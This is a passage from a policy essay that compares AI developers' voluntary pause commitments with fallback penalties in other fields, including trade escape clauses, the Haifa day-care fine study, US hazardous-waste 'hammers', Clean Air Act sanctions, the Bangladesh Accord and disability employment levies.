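Two changes would make the pause more credible, but they affect the main duty differently. The first is to make the company lose more by walking away, for example by giving an outsider the power to enforce the promise. If it would lose more than 50 that way, the company would build the safeguards. The second is to reduce what the company loses by pausing, as Anthropic's 2023 promise to manage its finances to support a pause would have done. That promise would have made a pause more likely in an emergency, but a company that can pause comfortably has less reason to hurry with its safeguards.

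Even a regulator with the power to enforce a fallback may prefer to renegotiate it. Suppose the law requires a halt that would cost the company 90, but the safeguards are so nearly finished that the halt is worth only 30 to the public. The company offers extra monitoring instead, which would cost it 50 and be worth 40 to the public. Both sides gain by accepting, but other companies will then expect the same deal and treat the fallback as costing 50. Of the 100 firms in the model, 90 would build safeguards to avoid the full halt, but only 50 would build them to avoid the monitoring. Renegotiating can therefore be sensible in each individual case and still remove nearly half of the law's effect.

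A company doesn't need another party's agreement to amend a voluntary promise. Anthropic amended its own in February 2026, and OpenAI announced it would do the same when Astra approached the Critical level.

### Escape at a price

A rule with no exceptions can also fail, because people abandon it when circumstances change enough. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) examines how trade agreements deal with this. Most contain an escape clause, which lets a country suspend part of what it agreed to without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner argued that such a clause works only if a country has to give something up to use it.

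In their model, two countries set trade barriers in round after round. Each does better if both keep barriers low, but each is tempted to raise its own. In every round, an unpredictable shock makes domestic firms push harder or less hard for protection, which changes how much a country would gain from raising its barriers. Call this gain B. A country can keep to the agreement, use the escape clause at a cost k, or cheat, after which cooperation ends for good. Let K be the highest price a country would pay to stay in the agreement. Then:

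1. If B is less than k, the country keeps its barriers low.
2. If B is at least k, and k is no more than K, it pays, protects its industry for a while, and returns to cooperation.
3. If B and k are both above K, it cheats and the agreement collapses.

The agreement achieves little if k is so low that countries escape constantly, but if k is too high, they abandon the agreement under pressure. The model of the firm has the same structure, with k as the cost of the fallback and K as the cost of abandoning the commitment.

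Trade law offers some support for the prediction that countries use the less burdensome exit more often. A country that used the main escape clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization, had to compensate the affected exporters or face retaliation. If it instead alleged that foreign firms were selling at unfairly low prices ("dumping"), it could get protection without paying compensation. Rosendorff and Milner cite figures that work out at about six cases a year under the American escape clause from 1975 to 1990, and about thirteen antidumping petitions a year from 1994 to 1999. The comparison is rough because the periods differ.

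Rosendorff and Milner also distinguish an escape clause from renegotiation. The original agreement sets what a country must give up to use the clause, so the country can leave temporarily without reopening the terms. The clause can also make an agreement possible, since governments may refuse to sign one they can never suspend.

When promises are voluntary, some fallbacks that look harmful in the model of the firm could still increase total protection by persuading more firms to make the promise. With q × s at 60, a fallback that costs 40 and gives a fifth of X's protection reduces total protection from 60 to 52. But if it persuaded another 16 similar firms to make the promise, and they would otherwise have offered no protection, the total would be slightly above 60.

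The trade model makes several assumptions that are doubtful for an AI developer. It assumes that countries deal with each other indefinitely, that a country escaping its obligation visibly penalises itself, and that an international body checks that it has done so. The country accepts the penalty because its partners would otherwise stop cooperating. A developer that departs from its own framework has no such partner. OpenAI would have to admit publicly that it had lowered its safeguards in response to a rival, but the harm to it would probably be small next to the revenue from a leading model.

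### Prices and sanctions

So far the firm has treated every consequence as a price. Lawyers often object that this misses the point of a prohibition. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the law professor Robert Cooter tried to reconcile the two views. He defined a price as money required for doing what is permitted and a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden, according to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of the article in the American Enterprise Institute's journal *Regulation*.

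People respond differently to prices and sanctions. A price usually rises smoothly, so a factory that pays for each tonne of pollution compares the cost of one more tonne with the benefit. With a sanction, the penalty jumps at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct. It is usually large enough that most people comply, so increasing it slightly has little effect, while moving the line has much more.

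Cooter advised using whichever instrument needs information that is easier to obtain. If officials can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is best, they should charge a price. If they know what good conduct looks like but can't measure the harm, they should set a standard and impose a sanction for failing to meet it.

By this test, sanctions seem to suit catastrophic risks from AI better. Nobody can say how much a particular release adds to the expected harm from a future pandemic, but testers can check whether experts can break a model's safeguards. However, "good conduct" is only partly known, since developers still disagree about how strong the safeguards must be. And if a halt is a sanction, developers have a strong incentive to argue about where the line is. Anthropic's research threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, so the difference between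 an estimate of 1.97 times and one of 2 times could matter more than the length of any delay.

Cooter's theory assumes that officials draw the line and measure conduct against it. In a safety framework, the developer does both.

### The day-care experiment

Adding a penalty can make a duty less likely to be met if people see the penalty as a price. The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children. The contract didn't mention any consequence for lateness.

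For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for arriving more than ten minutes late. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The other four centres were the control group. After twelve weeks, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the count continued for another four weeks.

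| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the fine had gone. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and couldn't rule out either.

One explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the manager might have expelled their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they faced. They tested this gradually, with lateness rising over several weeks. Dropping the fine didn't make the manager seem any stricter.

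The other explanation is that social norms changed. Parents who had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse came to see it as a service they could buy. This easily explains why lateness rose, but it explains why lateness stayed high only if people go on treating something as a commodity after it becomes free.

The information explanation fits the model of the firm well, since naming a fallback can raise q by making failure easier to see. The danger is that naming one can also lower s. A company that promises safeguards without saying what happens if it fails might fear new laws, lawsuits or a staff revolt. It has less to fear if everyone accepts that the consequence is a published explanation.

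The experiment covered only ten centres, a trivial offence and a small fine, and Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Online surveys that describe a similar day-care centre also provide contrary evidence. Respondents become less willing to arrive late when there is a fine, and return to their earlier answers when it is removed. They may not know how they would behave with a real child and teacher, but the results are a reason not to treat the Haifa finding as a general law.

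A laboratory experiment suggests that fines make selfish people more likely to do what they were paid to do and public-spirited people less likely. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a tedious task. Those who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Depending on their group, they owed the partner nothing, a small fine, or a fine in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups because the fines' two effects offset each other.

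In a fourth group, the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner. Public-spirited people now did the task more often, presumably because they could no longer think of the fine as compensation for the extra work. A pause also compensates nobody, so it is harder than a payment to mistake for a purchase. Companies may not behave like people in a laboratory, but some of Anthropic's staff chose to work there partly because of its promise to pause. A fallback that made dangerous releases feel like an ordinary business expense could weaken that kind of motivation.

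### Penalties that draw out information

A fallback can also be useful because a firm may reveal information to avoid it. In contract law, courts use default rules to fill gaps in contracts. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea of a "penalty default", which fills the gap in a way that at least one party will dislike. As Boardman (2013) explains in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, the aim is to make the parties disclose information by agreeing on something else. Since Ayres and Gertner introduced the idea, scholars have argued about which real rules, if any, work this way.

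A common example is the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for replacement, and the mill stood idle. The court held that the carrier didn't have to pay for losses it had no reason to foresee. A customer who could lose an unusually large amount therefore has a reason to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then charge more or take more care.

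Anthropic's 2024 rule, which required it to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise, has a similar structure. Suppose it costs a developer 5 to show that a harmless model is harmless, and 50 to build safeguards. If everyone presumes that models are safe, the developer has no reason to spend the 5, and the public learns nothing. If everyone presumes that models are dangerous, a developer with a harmless model will spend the 5 to show that it is harmless. A developer that can't show this has to build the safeguards or hold the model back.

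This assumes that weak evidence won't pass. In a contract dispute, the other party can challenge the evidence and a court decides. Anthropic assessed its own evidence about its own models, so it could also escape the presumption by accepting a weak argument. If an outside judge assessed the evidence, the same rule would put much more pressure on the company without a new penalty.

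## Do severe automatic consequences get the main duty done?

A severe fallback puts pressure on a firm only if the firm expects it to take effect. Lawmakers have sometimes tried to guarantee this by writing a law that imposes a harsh consequence on a set date unless the responsible party has done its main duty by then. Nobody then has to decide to impose the consequence, though someone may still be able to cancel it.

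### The hammers in American waste law

In 1976, the US Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write rules for hazardous waste. The agency issued its main rules between 1980 and 1982, under a court order, while a new administration was planning to deregulate industry. Hill (1991), in *An Overview of RCRA*, describes how missed deadlines, weak enforcement and a scandal over political favouritism cost the agency Congress's trust. (RCRA is the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the 1976 law, and Hill was a lawyer at the agency.)

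Congress amended the law in November 1984 and set 76 deadlines. It attached a "hammer" to eight of them, meaning a rule that would take effect automatically if EPA missed the date. Porter (1986), who ran EPA's waste programmes, called these provisions "more draconian" than the agency's normal requirements.

The best-known hammers concerned land disposal, which includes burying waste in landfills, leaving it in ponds and injecting it into deep wells. EPA's main duty was to set treatment standards for how far a company must detoxify a waste before putting it in the ground. If EPA set no standard in time, the law banned land disposal of that waste unless a company could show that nothing hazardous would escape from the site.

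EPA owed the main duty, but the ban would mostly hurt the companies that produced the waste, so it worked like a penalty default. Companies usually gain when a regulator is slow, but these companies had a reason to want EPA to finish on time, because they could tolerate a strict standard more easily than a ban. The Environmental Defense Fund (2010), a campaign group, quotes a passage that describes this as the main advantage of hammers, which "reverse the normal incentives of regulated entities" to delay.

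#### How many deadlines did EPA meet?

Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), checked EPA's progress in April 1988, when 66 of the 76 deadlines had passed. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988) reports these results:

| | Deadlines passed | Tasks completed | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hammer | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Without a hammer | 62 | 24 | 39% |

EPA also nearly completed the fourth task, which was to decide 150 petitions to exempt particular wastes from control. It decided 147 by the deadline. The remaining three lost their temporary exemptions, as the law required.

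These numbers suggest that hammers help, but only four tasks had them. If hammers made no difference and the 27 completed tasks were a random selection from the 66, at least three of the four tasks with hammers would be among them about 18% of the time. Congress presumably also put hammers on the tasks it cared about most, and EPA might have done those first even without hammers. The director of EPA's waste office told GAO that the office didn't have enough money or staff to meet every deadline, so it had to choose. It suspended work on listing several wastes because the director expected a lot of effort for little result.

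#### Hard hammer, soft hammer, no hammer

The treatment standards offer a better comparison, because EPA had to do much the same job under three different consequences.

Congress set early deadlines for solvents and dioxins, and for a group of mostly liquid wastes called the California list. It told EPA to divide the other wastes already listed as hazardous into thirds, with deadlines in 1988, 1989 and 1990. The complete ban, or hard hammer, applied to the early groups and to any waste still without a standard in May 1990.

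For the first two thirds of the scheduled wastes, Congress provided only a soft hammer. If EPA missed the deadline, a company could still put the waste in a landfill or pond with a double liner, a system for collecting leaks, and groundwater monitoring. The company also had to certify that it had looked for treatment and that disposal was the only practical alternative. EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes* (1989) explains that even these conditions didn't apply to deep wells.

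| If EPA missed the date | Wastes and deadline | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|
| Hard hammer | Solvents and dioxins, November 8, 1986 | Issued standards on November 7 |
| Hard hammer | California list, July 8, 1987 | Issued a rule on July 8 |
| Soft hammer | First third, August 8, 1988 | Set standards for only some of the wastes |
| Soft hammer | Second third, June 8, 1989 | Left more than 100 waste codes without standards |
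| Hard hammer | Everything left, May 8, 1990 | Issued standards on May 8 |
| No automatic consequence | Wastes listed after 1984, six months after listing | Missed the deadlines |

EPA set no standards in the first third for any of the discarded commercial chemicals on two of its lists, according to its *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes* (1988). But on the day the hard hammer was due in May 1990, EPA (1990) announced a rule covering 349 listed wastes, including those it had left under the soft hammer.

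The Environmental Defense Fund sued over the missed deadlines for wastes listed after 1984, and EPA agreed to a new schedule. According to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, that case and another lawsuit prompted four further rounds of rules between 1991 and 1998.

EPA ranked the wastes by danger and volume, so its priorities could explain why it was on time with solvents and dioxins. They don't easily explain why it was also on time in May 1990 with the listed wastes it had ranked lowest. The comparison with newly listed wastes is less fair, because six months is a very short time to write a rule. EPA may also have been sensible to leave some wastes under the soft hammer, since it knew it had until 1990. If so, the soft deadlines had little effect, and the agency was planning around the hard one.

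#### What EPA gave up to be on time

Even when EPA issued a rule on time, companies didn't always treat their waste on schedule. The May 1990 rule gave them at least three more months to comply because they couldn't use the available treatment capacity immediately, as EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Third Third Scheduled Wastes* (1990) explains. Where there wasn't enough capacity, EPA could allow up to two years. Congress had permitted these extensions, so EPA could avoid the ban with a rule that didn't take full effect until May 1992.

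The California list rule was also less complete than its date suggests. EPA wrote treatment standards for only some of the wastes on the list and let Congress's ban take effect for those containing cyanides or metals. GAO counted the task as complete, which seems fair, but for those wastes the fallback had replaced the main duty.

Work without deadlines suffered. EPA estimated that about 2,500 of the 5,000 hazardous waste facilities might be leaking and need cleanup, and GAO warned that the cleanup could take until 2025. EPA had made very little progress on it, partly because it gave priority to work with statutory deadlines. It also fell behind on supervising the closure of disposal sites, which was one of the last chances to make their owners pay for any future cleanup.

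Speed can also make the rules worse. In 1989, laboratories complained that they might have to meet hundreds of separate standards for a single drum of mixed chemicals. EPA sympathised but wrote that it lacked the time and resources to fix the problem, "given the pressing statutory deadlines". It set alternative standards for these drums the next year.

*Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester 2024), a law review article on missed deadlines, adds that the default rule may be bad because Congress often writes it without the agency's technical knowledge. The 1990 law on nutrition labels avoided this problem by making the Food and Drug Administration's own proposals final if the agency missed its deadline, but this meant a hurried draft could become binding.

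Sylvester also points out that the default has to fall within a narrow range. It must be bad enough to make the agency act, but not so bad that Congress would oppose letting it take effect. A ban on burying one kind of waste was apparently within that range, but other automatic consequences have been outside it.

### Clean Air Act sanctions

Under the Clean Air Act, each American state must write a plan for meeting national air quality standards. If EPA finds that a plan is missing or inadequate, or that the state isn't carrying it out, the state has 18 months to fix the problem. If it doesn't, anyone who builds or expands a large factory in the affected area must offset each tonne of pollution the factory adds with cuts of at least two tonnes elsewhere. Six months later, the area also loses some federal highway money. Under the federal regulation, published in the eCFR, these sanctions "automatically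 apply" in a set order.

Between 1990 and October 1997, EPA made 855 findings that could lead to sanctions. It imposed sanctions in only 14 cases, and the area lost highway funds in just two of those. In *Highway Fund Sanctions for Clean Air Act Violations*, a report by Congress's research service, McCarthy (1997) concludes that the threat is often enough because states generally submit acceptable plans within the 18 months.

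Even the figure of 14 overstates how often EPA chose to punish a state. In six of the cases, the deadline passed during a government shutdown that had closed the agency, and the sanctions ended within a month, once the government reopened. These six are probably the clearest examples of an automatic consequence, because nobody was at work to prevent the sanctions.

A rate of 14 in 855 could mean that the threat of sanctions is so effective that EPA rarely has to carry it out. It could also mean that EPA accepts weak plans to avoid a fight, and the count doesn't show which. Although the sanctions are automatic, EPA has a lot of control over whether they take effect, because the 18 months begin only when it makes a formal finding and end when it accepts the state's correction.

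The sanctions also punish a state for lacking an adequate plan or failing to carry it out, not for having dirty air. Congress originally wanted states to meet the smog standard by 1975, but many areas still violated it thirty years later. The sanctions may well have succeeded in getting states to write better plans, but we can't infer much about air quality from a high rate of compliance with the planning duty.

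The highway sanction is also milder than it sounds. It exempts public transport, several kinds of traffic management, and projects that mainly improve safety. The law in force in 1997 kept highway money available for four years, so a state that corrected its plan in that time usually received the money late rather than losing it. EPA can also postpone sanctions. For example, if monitors show that an area now meets the standard, EPA can suspend some planning duties and the sanctions attached to them, according to its *Status of Active Sanctions Clocks under the Clean Air Act*.

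Officials who can start a sanction at will can also use the threat of it for purposes it wasn't designed for. In 2019, EPA warned California that it could lose highway funds over its air plans, just after the federal government had moved to take away the state's power to set its own car standards. The Eno Center for Transportation's *EPA Threatens to Make California Transfer Highway Funding to Mass Transit Projects* suggests that the warning was retaliation for the state's lawsuit over those standards.

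#### When EPA wrote the plan itself

The Act's most drastic consequence is a federal plan. If a state still has no adequate plan two years after EPA's finding, EPA must write one and regulate the state's polluters directly. Both EPA and the states have generally considered this more burdensome than losing highway funds, and EPA has rarely imposed such a plan.

The Environmental Protection Agency drew up a fallback air-quality plan for six California counties in 1994, but only after a federal court ordered it to. McCarthy reports that many of the state's regulated industries considered the measures draconian. The plan took effect on February 14, 1995, and Congress cancelled it on April 10. The court could force the agency to impose the fallback, but neither could stop Congress from changing the law.

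### The car standards of 1970

Congress had already faced this problem with cars. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required manufacturers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. Congress knew the companies didn't yet have the technology and wanted to force them to develop it. If a model failed the test, its maker couldn't legally sell it, and the penalty for selling it anyway was up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost at the time.

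The only official way to get more time was a one-year suspension of a standard. EPA could grant one if a company had made every good-faith effort, the technology wasn't available, and the delay was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare. The National Academy of Sciences was to study the technology, and EPA had to consider its findings. EPA also had to set an interim standard for that year, so the companies would still have to make some progress.

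In 1972, the manufacturers asked EPA to suspend the 1975 standards. EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused, and they appealed. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent the decision back to EPA. The Academy had concluded that the necessary technology wasn't available. EPA had reached the opposite conclusion by taking test results from cars that mostly failed and adjusting them with its own assumptions about what future cars could do. The companies first had to show that the technology was unavailable, but the court held that EPA then had to show that its prediction was reliable, and that EPA had not done so.

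The judges also compared the two mistakes EPA could make. Wrongly granting a delay would make the air somewhat dirtier for a year, while wrongly refusing one might force companies to stop making many of their cars, and workers throughout the economy could lose their jobs. The court considered wrongful refusal much more dangerous, so it required EPA to have strong evidence before refusing a delay. The ban's severity was meant to push the companies, but it became a reason not to enforce the ban.

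Ruckelshaus granted the one-year suspension in April 1973. More delays followed:

| When | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1973 | EPA | Hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide standards moved from 1975 to 1976 |
| July 1973 | EPA | Nitrogen oxide standard moved from 1976 to 1977 |
| June 1974 | Congress, during the energy crisis | Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide moved to 1977, nitrogen oxides to 1978 |
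| March 1975 | EPA | Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide moved to 1978, partly over fears that the new equipment emitted sulphuric acid |
| August 1977 | Congress | Hydrocarbons moved to 1980 and carbon monoxide to 1981; a weaker nitrogen oxide standard set for 1981 |

The original hydrocarbon standard applied from the 1980 model year, five years late. The carbon monoxide standard applied from 1981, six years late, and some models got a further waiver. Congress restored the original limit for nitrogen oxides in 1990, and new cars first had to meet it during a phase-in that began with the 1994 model year.

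This is a clear case of time inconsistency. Threatening to stop car sales made sense in 1970, but as each deadline approached, carrying out the threat looked worse than another delay. The companies could foresee this. A manufacturer that had spent heavily to meet the standard would also have lost money when the government excused its competitors.

The threat did have some effect. EPA's interim standards for 1975 still required cuts of more than half from the 1970 level in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and to meet them most new American cars came with a catalytic converter, a device that cleans the exhaust. Without the original target, which looked impossible, the industry would probably have adopted converters later. But in 1975 companies only had to meet the interim standards, which they could do. The ban gave EPA a strong bargaining position, and the resulting compromise produced much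 of the reduction in emissions.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Inspectors paid by clothing brands had visited factories in the building without preventing the disaster. Within weeks, brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding five-year contract. More than 200 brands eventually joined the Accord, which covered about 1,600 factories.

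The Accord divided the work into steps:

1. Independent engineers inspected each factory's structure, wiring and fire safety, and the Accord published the results.
2. The owner agreed a repair plan with a deadline for each item. The brands had to make sure the factory could afford the repairs, for example through loans or better prices.
3. If the factory fell behind, the Accord's staff notified it that it was not complying, and then sent a formal warning.
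4. If the factory still refused, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it.

The staff had to judge whether a factory was refusing or only struggling, so the consequence wasn't strictly automatic. But a brand couldn't keep placing orders with a dangerous factory just because it was cheap. If a brand broke its own promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the award.

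When the first agreement expired in May 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections, and the figure later passed 90%. By 2021, nearly 200 factories had lost the right to supply the Accord's brands. The Accord carried out its threat far more often than EPA imposed its air sanctions, and factory owners could see this.

However, most factories missed their original deadlines. In 2015, labour groups found that many of H&M's preferred suppliers hadn't finished basic repairs such as installing proper fire exits. If the Accord had dropped every late factory, it would have had few left and put huge numbers of people out of work. Instead, it used the staged warnings to give factories more time, and reserved the final step for those that wouldn't cooperate. That looks like the right choice, but it means the written deadlines weren't the ones the Accord enforced.

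The unions used the arbitration clause too. In 2016, they brought claims against two brands, accusing them of failing to make their suppliers carry out repairs on time and failing to help pay for the repairs. The tribunal in The Hague ruled in 2017 that it could hear the claims, and both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers. The settlements kept the brands' names secret, which protected them from much of the embarrassment that might have deterred others.

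#### What made the factories repair their buildings?

The repair rate doesn't by itself show that the threat of lost orders worked, because the Accord also brought engineers, money and public attention after a disaster, and there was no control group. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a separate programme set up by mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, provides a partial comparison. It didn't let unions take brands to arbitration, but it did exclude factories that failed to make repairs. The Alliance reported in 2018 that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs and that it had suspended 178 factories.

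So the loss of orders, a penalty that both the Accord and the Alliance used, may have mattered more than arbitration. But the Alliance covered fewer factories and reported its own results, and its members might have done less if the stricter Accord hadn't been operating alongside it.

Critics objected that factory owners paid for most of the repairs while brands kept pushing prices down. Mark Anner, a labour researcher, found that the price of Bangladeshi trousers sold to American buyers fell by about 13% in the years after the collapse. Excluding a factory could also hurt the workers the Accord was meant to protect, who might lose their jobs or stay in a dangerous building that now supplied other buyers. Small subcontractors were often outside the programme.

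The Accord's power also depended on Bangladesh letting it operate. A factory that had lost its orders went to court, and in 2018 the country's High Court ordered the Accord to close its local office. After a long dispute, the Accord agreed to hand its inspections to a new national body that factory owners help govern. That body took over in 2020. As in California, those who bore the consequence fought the institution that imposed it, but in Bangladesh most of the repairs had already been made.

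### What an AI pause promise has in common with these rules

The table sets the cases beside a developer's promise to pause. It leaves out the soft hammer, because that consequence wasn't severe.

| Consequence | What sets it off | Who can call it off | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard hammer | A date passes without a rule | Congress | Producers of a particular waste |
| Loss of highway funds | An EPA finding, then two years without a correction | EPA, by accepting the correction; Congress | One area |
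| Federal air plan | An EPA finding, then two years without an adequate plan | EPA, by approving a state plan; Congress | Polluters in one area |
| Ban on car sales | A model year begins | EPA, for a year at a time; Congress | Potentially a whole industry |
| Loss of factory orders | Warnings, then a finding of refusal | The Accord, but no single brand | One factory and its workers |
| AI pause | The developer's own finding | The developer | The developer |

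An AI developer's promise to pause is severe and names the consequence in advance, but it lacks the hard hammer's simple trigger. Anyone could tell on May 9, 1990 whether EPA had issued a rule, whereas a finding about a model or its safeguards requires judgment. A developer could still tie part of its promise to a date, for example by agreeing to stop a training run if it hadn't published a safeguards report by a fixed day. Outsiders could check whether it met that deadline, though the deadline would guarantee only a report, not safety, much as the air sanctions produced plans but not clean air.

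In several of these cases, whether the consequence stayed in force depended on its size. A ban on burying one waste or buying from one factory left the rest of the industry running, so the authorities could carry it out without causing a crisis. A pause at one AI company is also much smaller than a shutdown of the car industry, which makes it easier to carry out, but the developer's managers bear the whole loss. OpenAI made the loss bearable by stopping only the Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements. A partial pause like this can be a good way to keep a fallback in force, provided that someone other than the developer checks that the remaining work is safe.

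The main duty also has to be possible. EPA could write treatment standards by May 1990 if it worked hard enough, and the factories could install fire doors. The carmakers probably couldn't have met the full standards in 1975, and once the court doubted that they could, the ban became very hard to defend. Anthropic's former promise to pause had the same weakness, because the company came to believe that no single developer could build the safeguards for later levels. When a duty with a severe consequence is impossible to meet, it needs a demanding but achievable interim standard, like the one set for cars, or people will eventually remove both the duty and the consequence.

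Investors and customers would lose money in a pause, which gives them a reason to play the part that waste producers played for EPA and press the AI developer to finish its safeguards early. The same threatened loss also gives investors a reason to press the developer to find that the model is below the threshold, or to change the promise. Waste producers couldn't easily get rid of the ban in similar ways, by persuading EPA to call a waste harmless or to choose a later date.

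## What happens when a firm may pay instead of complying?

Congress threatened to ban burying waste because almost nobody would want the ban to take effect. Having to pay instead of complying is a milder consequence, and some firms choose it. Some laws openly offer payment as an alternative to compliance, and firms treat it as one under others that call it a penalty.

### A levy for each unfilled job

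About a third of OECD countries set employers a quota for disabled workers. In Germany, employers with at least 20 jobs must fill one with a severely disabled worker, and those with at least 40 must fill two. Employers with 60 or more jobs have a quota of 5%. For each place they leave unfilled, they pay €155 to €405 a month if they employ some disabled people but too few, and €815 if they employ none. Smaller firms pay lower rates. A firm with 100 jobs and no disabled workers owes €48,900 a year for its five unfilled places (Rathaus Bremen, 2026).

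Until the 1970s, German employers could not pay instead of hiring disabled workers. The employment agency assigned workers to firms, which had to take them, according to BIH, the association of the offices that administer the levy. Firms can now pay a levy, but under the Social Code, in the text published by the Bundesagentur für Arbeit (the federal employment agency), paying it does not end the duty to employ. German law therefore follows the ranked reading. But when Germany raised the levy for firms with no disabled workers in 2024, it also abolished a separate fine of up to €10,000 for culpably neglecting the duty, so a firm that keeps paying now faces little penalty beyond the levy itself.

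Many firms keep paying. According to Pellmann (2026), a member of the German parliament, only about 40% of covered firms meet the quota. The trade union federation DGB reports in *Zunehmende Arbeitslosigkeit trifft schwerbehinderte Menschen besonders hart* (2026) that disabled people held 4.2% of jobs at the larger private employers in 2024, down from 4.4% in 2017, and that about a quarter of covered firms employed none.

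The DGB thinks the 2024 increase is working, because the share rose from 2.9% to 3.0% at firms with 20 to 39 workers and from 3.2% to 3.3% at those with 40 to 59. Changes that small could have many other causes, and the share didn't change at larger employers, where the top rate is highest. Berlin's government, the Senat, considers it unproven that the higher levy affects unemployment among disabled people.

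#### Just above and just below the line

Economists can better measure a levy's effect by comparing firms just below and just above the size at which the duty begins. In Austria, a firm must employ one disabled worker for every 25 non-disabled workers or pay a levy. The duty therefore applies to a firm with 25 non-disabled workers but not to one with 24, though the two should otherwise be much alike.

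*Do Financial Incentives Affect Firms' Demand For Disabled Workers?* (Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller, 2013) found that firms at the threshold employed about 0.04 more disabled workers each than they would have without the levy. This is a 12% increase, or one extra worker for every 25 firms. At higher thresholds, each additional required place led to about 0.08 more disabled workers per firm. Some firms adjusted their size around the threshold, which distorts the comparison, but the effect remained positive even in the most cautious estimate.

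The levy was low. An earlier version of the study, *Do Financial Incentives for Firms Promote Employment of Disabled Workers?* (2009), puts it at about €150 a month, or 8% of the median wage at firms near the threshold. Full compliance was also impossible, because the legal quota was 4% and registered disabled people made up only about 2% of the workforce.

The 2009 version also found that about half of the extra workers already worked for the firm when they registered as disabled, while 42% worked for another firm and only 8% had no job. Keeping a worker who becomes disabled is a benefit, but hiring one from another firm fills a place without doing much for disabled people as a group.

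Japan's employment quota for disabled people allows a comparison between firms that owe a levy for missing the quota and firms that don't. Mori and Sakamoto (2014), in *Economic Consequences of Employment Quota System for Disabled People*, studied manufacturers in 2008, when the quota was 1.8%. Firms with more than 300 regular workers owed 50,000 yen a month for each disabled worker they were short of the quota, while smaller firms had the same quota but owed nothing.

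At the larger firms, the number of disabled workers jumped by about 1 to 1.5 each time the quota rose by one. Estimates above 1 are doubtful, since the law required only one more worker, but the jump itself is clear. The smaller firms showed no jump, yet disabled workers made up 1.57% of their workforce overall, barely below the 1.69% at the larger firms. Mori and Sakamoto suggest that social norms and official pressure explain this. Japanese officials ask firms that miss the quota for years to submit hiring plans, and can publish the names of the worst, though they had named at most seven a year over the previous decade.

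In 2025, disabled people made up 2.41% of the workforce at Japanese companies, against a required 2.5%, and 46.0% of companies met the quota (Yamanashi Labour Bureau, 山梨労働局, *山梨県における令和７年障害者雇用状況集計結果*). In Yamanashi prefecture, nearly three quarters of the companies that missed the quota were short by one worker or less, so the share of firms that comply makes the shortfall look worse than it is.

#### When paying costs more than hiring

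If firms pay because the levy is cheap, a government can raise it. In 2010 Hungary raised its levy more than fivefold, to about €3,500 a year for each missing worker. A firm could fill a place by employing someone half-time at the minimum wage, which cost about 40% less than the levy, so hiring would have saved money even if the worker did nothing.

Krekó and Telegdy (2022), in *The Effects of a Disability Employment Quota*, found no jump in disabled employment at the 20-employee threshold before the levy increased. Afterwards, firms just above the threshold employed 0.24 to 0.29 more disabled workers on average, or at least 0.16 after correcting for firms that shrank to avoid the levy. When Hungary moved the threshold to 25 employees in 2012, the jump moved too, which is strong evidence that the policy caused it.

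Even so, quota fulfilment was only 26%, and revenue from the levy rose from 0.06% of GDP to 0.24%. The policy worked less well in regions where few disabled people lived. In the cost model, c includes the cost of finding a suitable worker and adapting the workplace, which can far exceed a half-time wage. A higher levy makes firms search harder, but it doesn't increase the number of disabled people available to hire.

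Germany's levy also had a partial effect. Hiesinger (2022), in *To Include or Not to Include?*, studied the 40-employee threshold, at which a firm must employ a second disabled worker. Some firms deliberately stayed below it, especially those with no disabled workers, which faced the largest increase in the levy.

| Country | Change in the duty | Extra disabled workers per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | From none to one | 0.04 |
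| Austria | Each further place | 0.08 |
| Hungary, after the increase | From none to one | 0.24 to 0.29 (at least 0.16) |
| Germany | From one to two | 0.39, less after correcting for firms that stay small |
| Japan, with a levy | Each further place | About 1 to 1.5 |
| Japan, without a levy | Each further place | No detectable jump |

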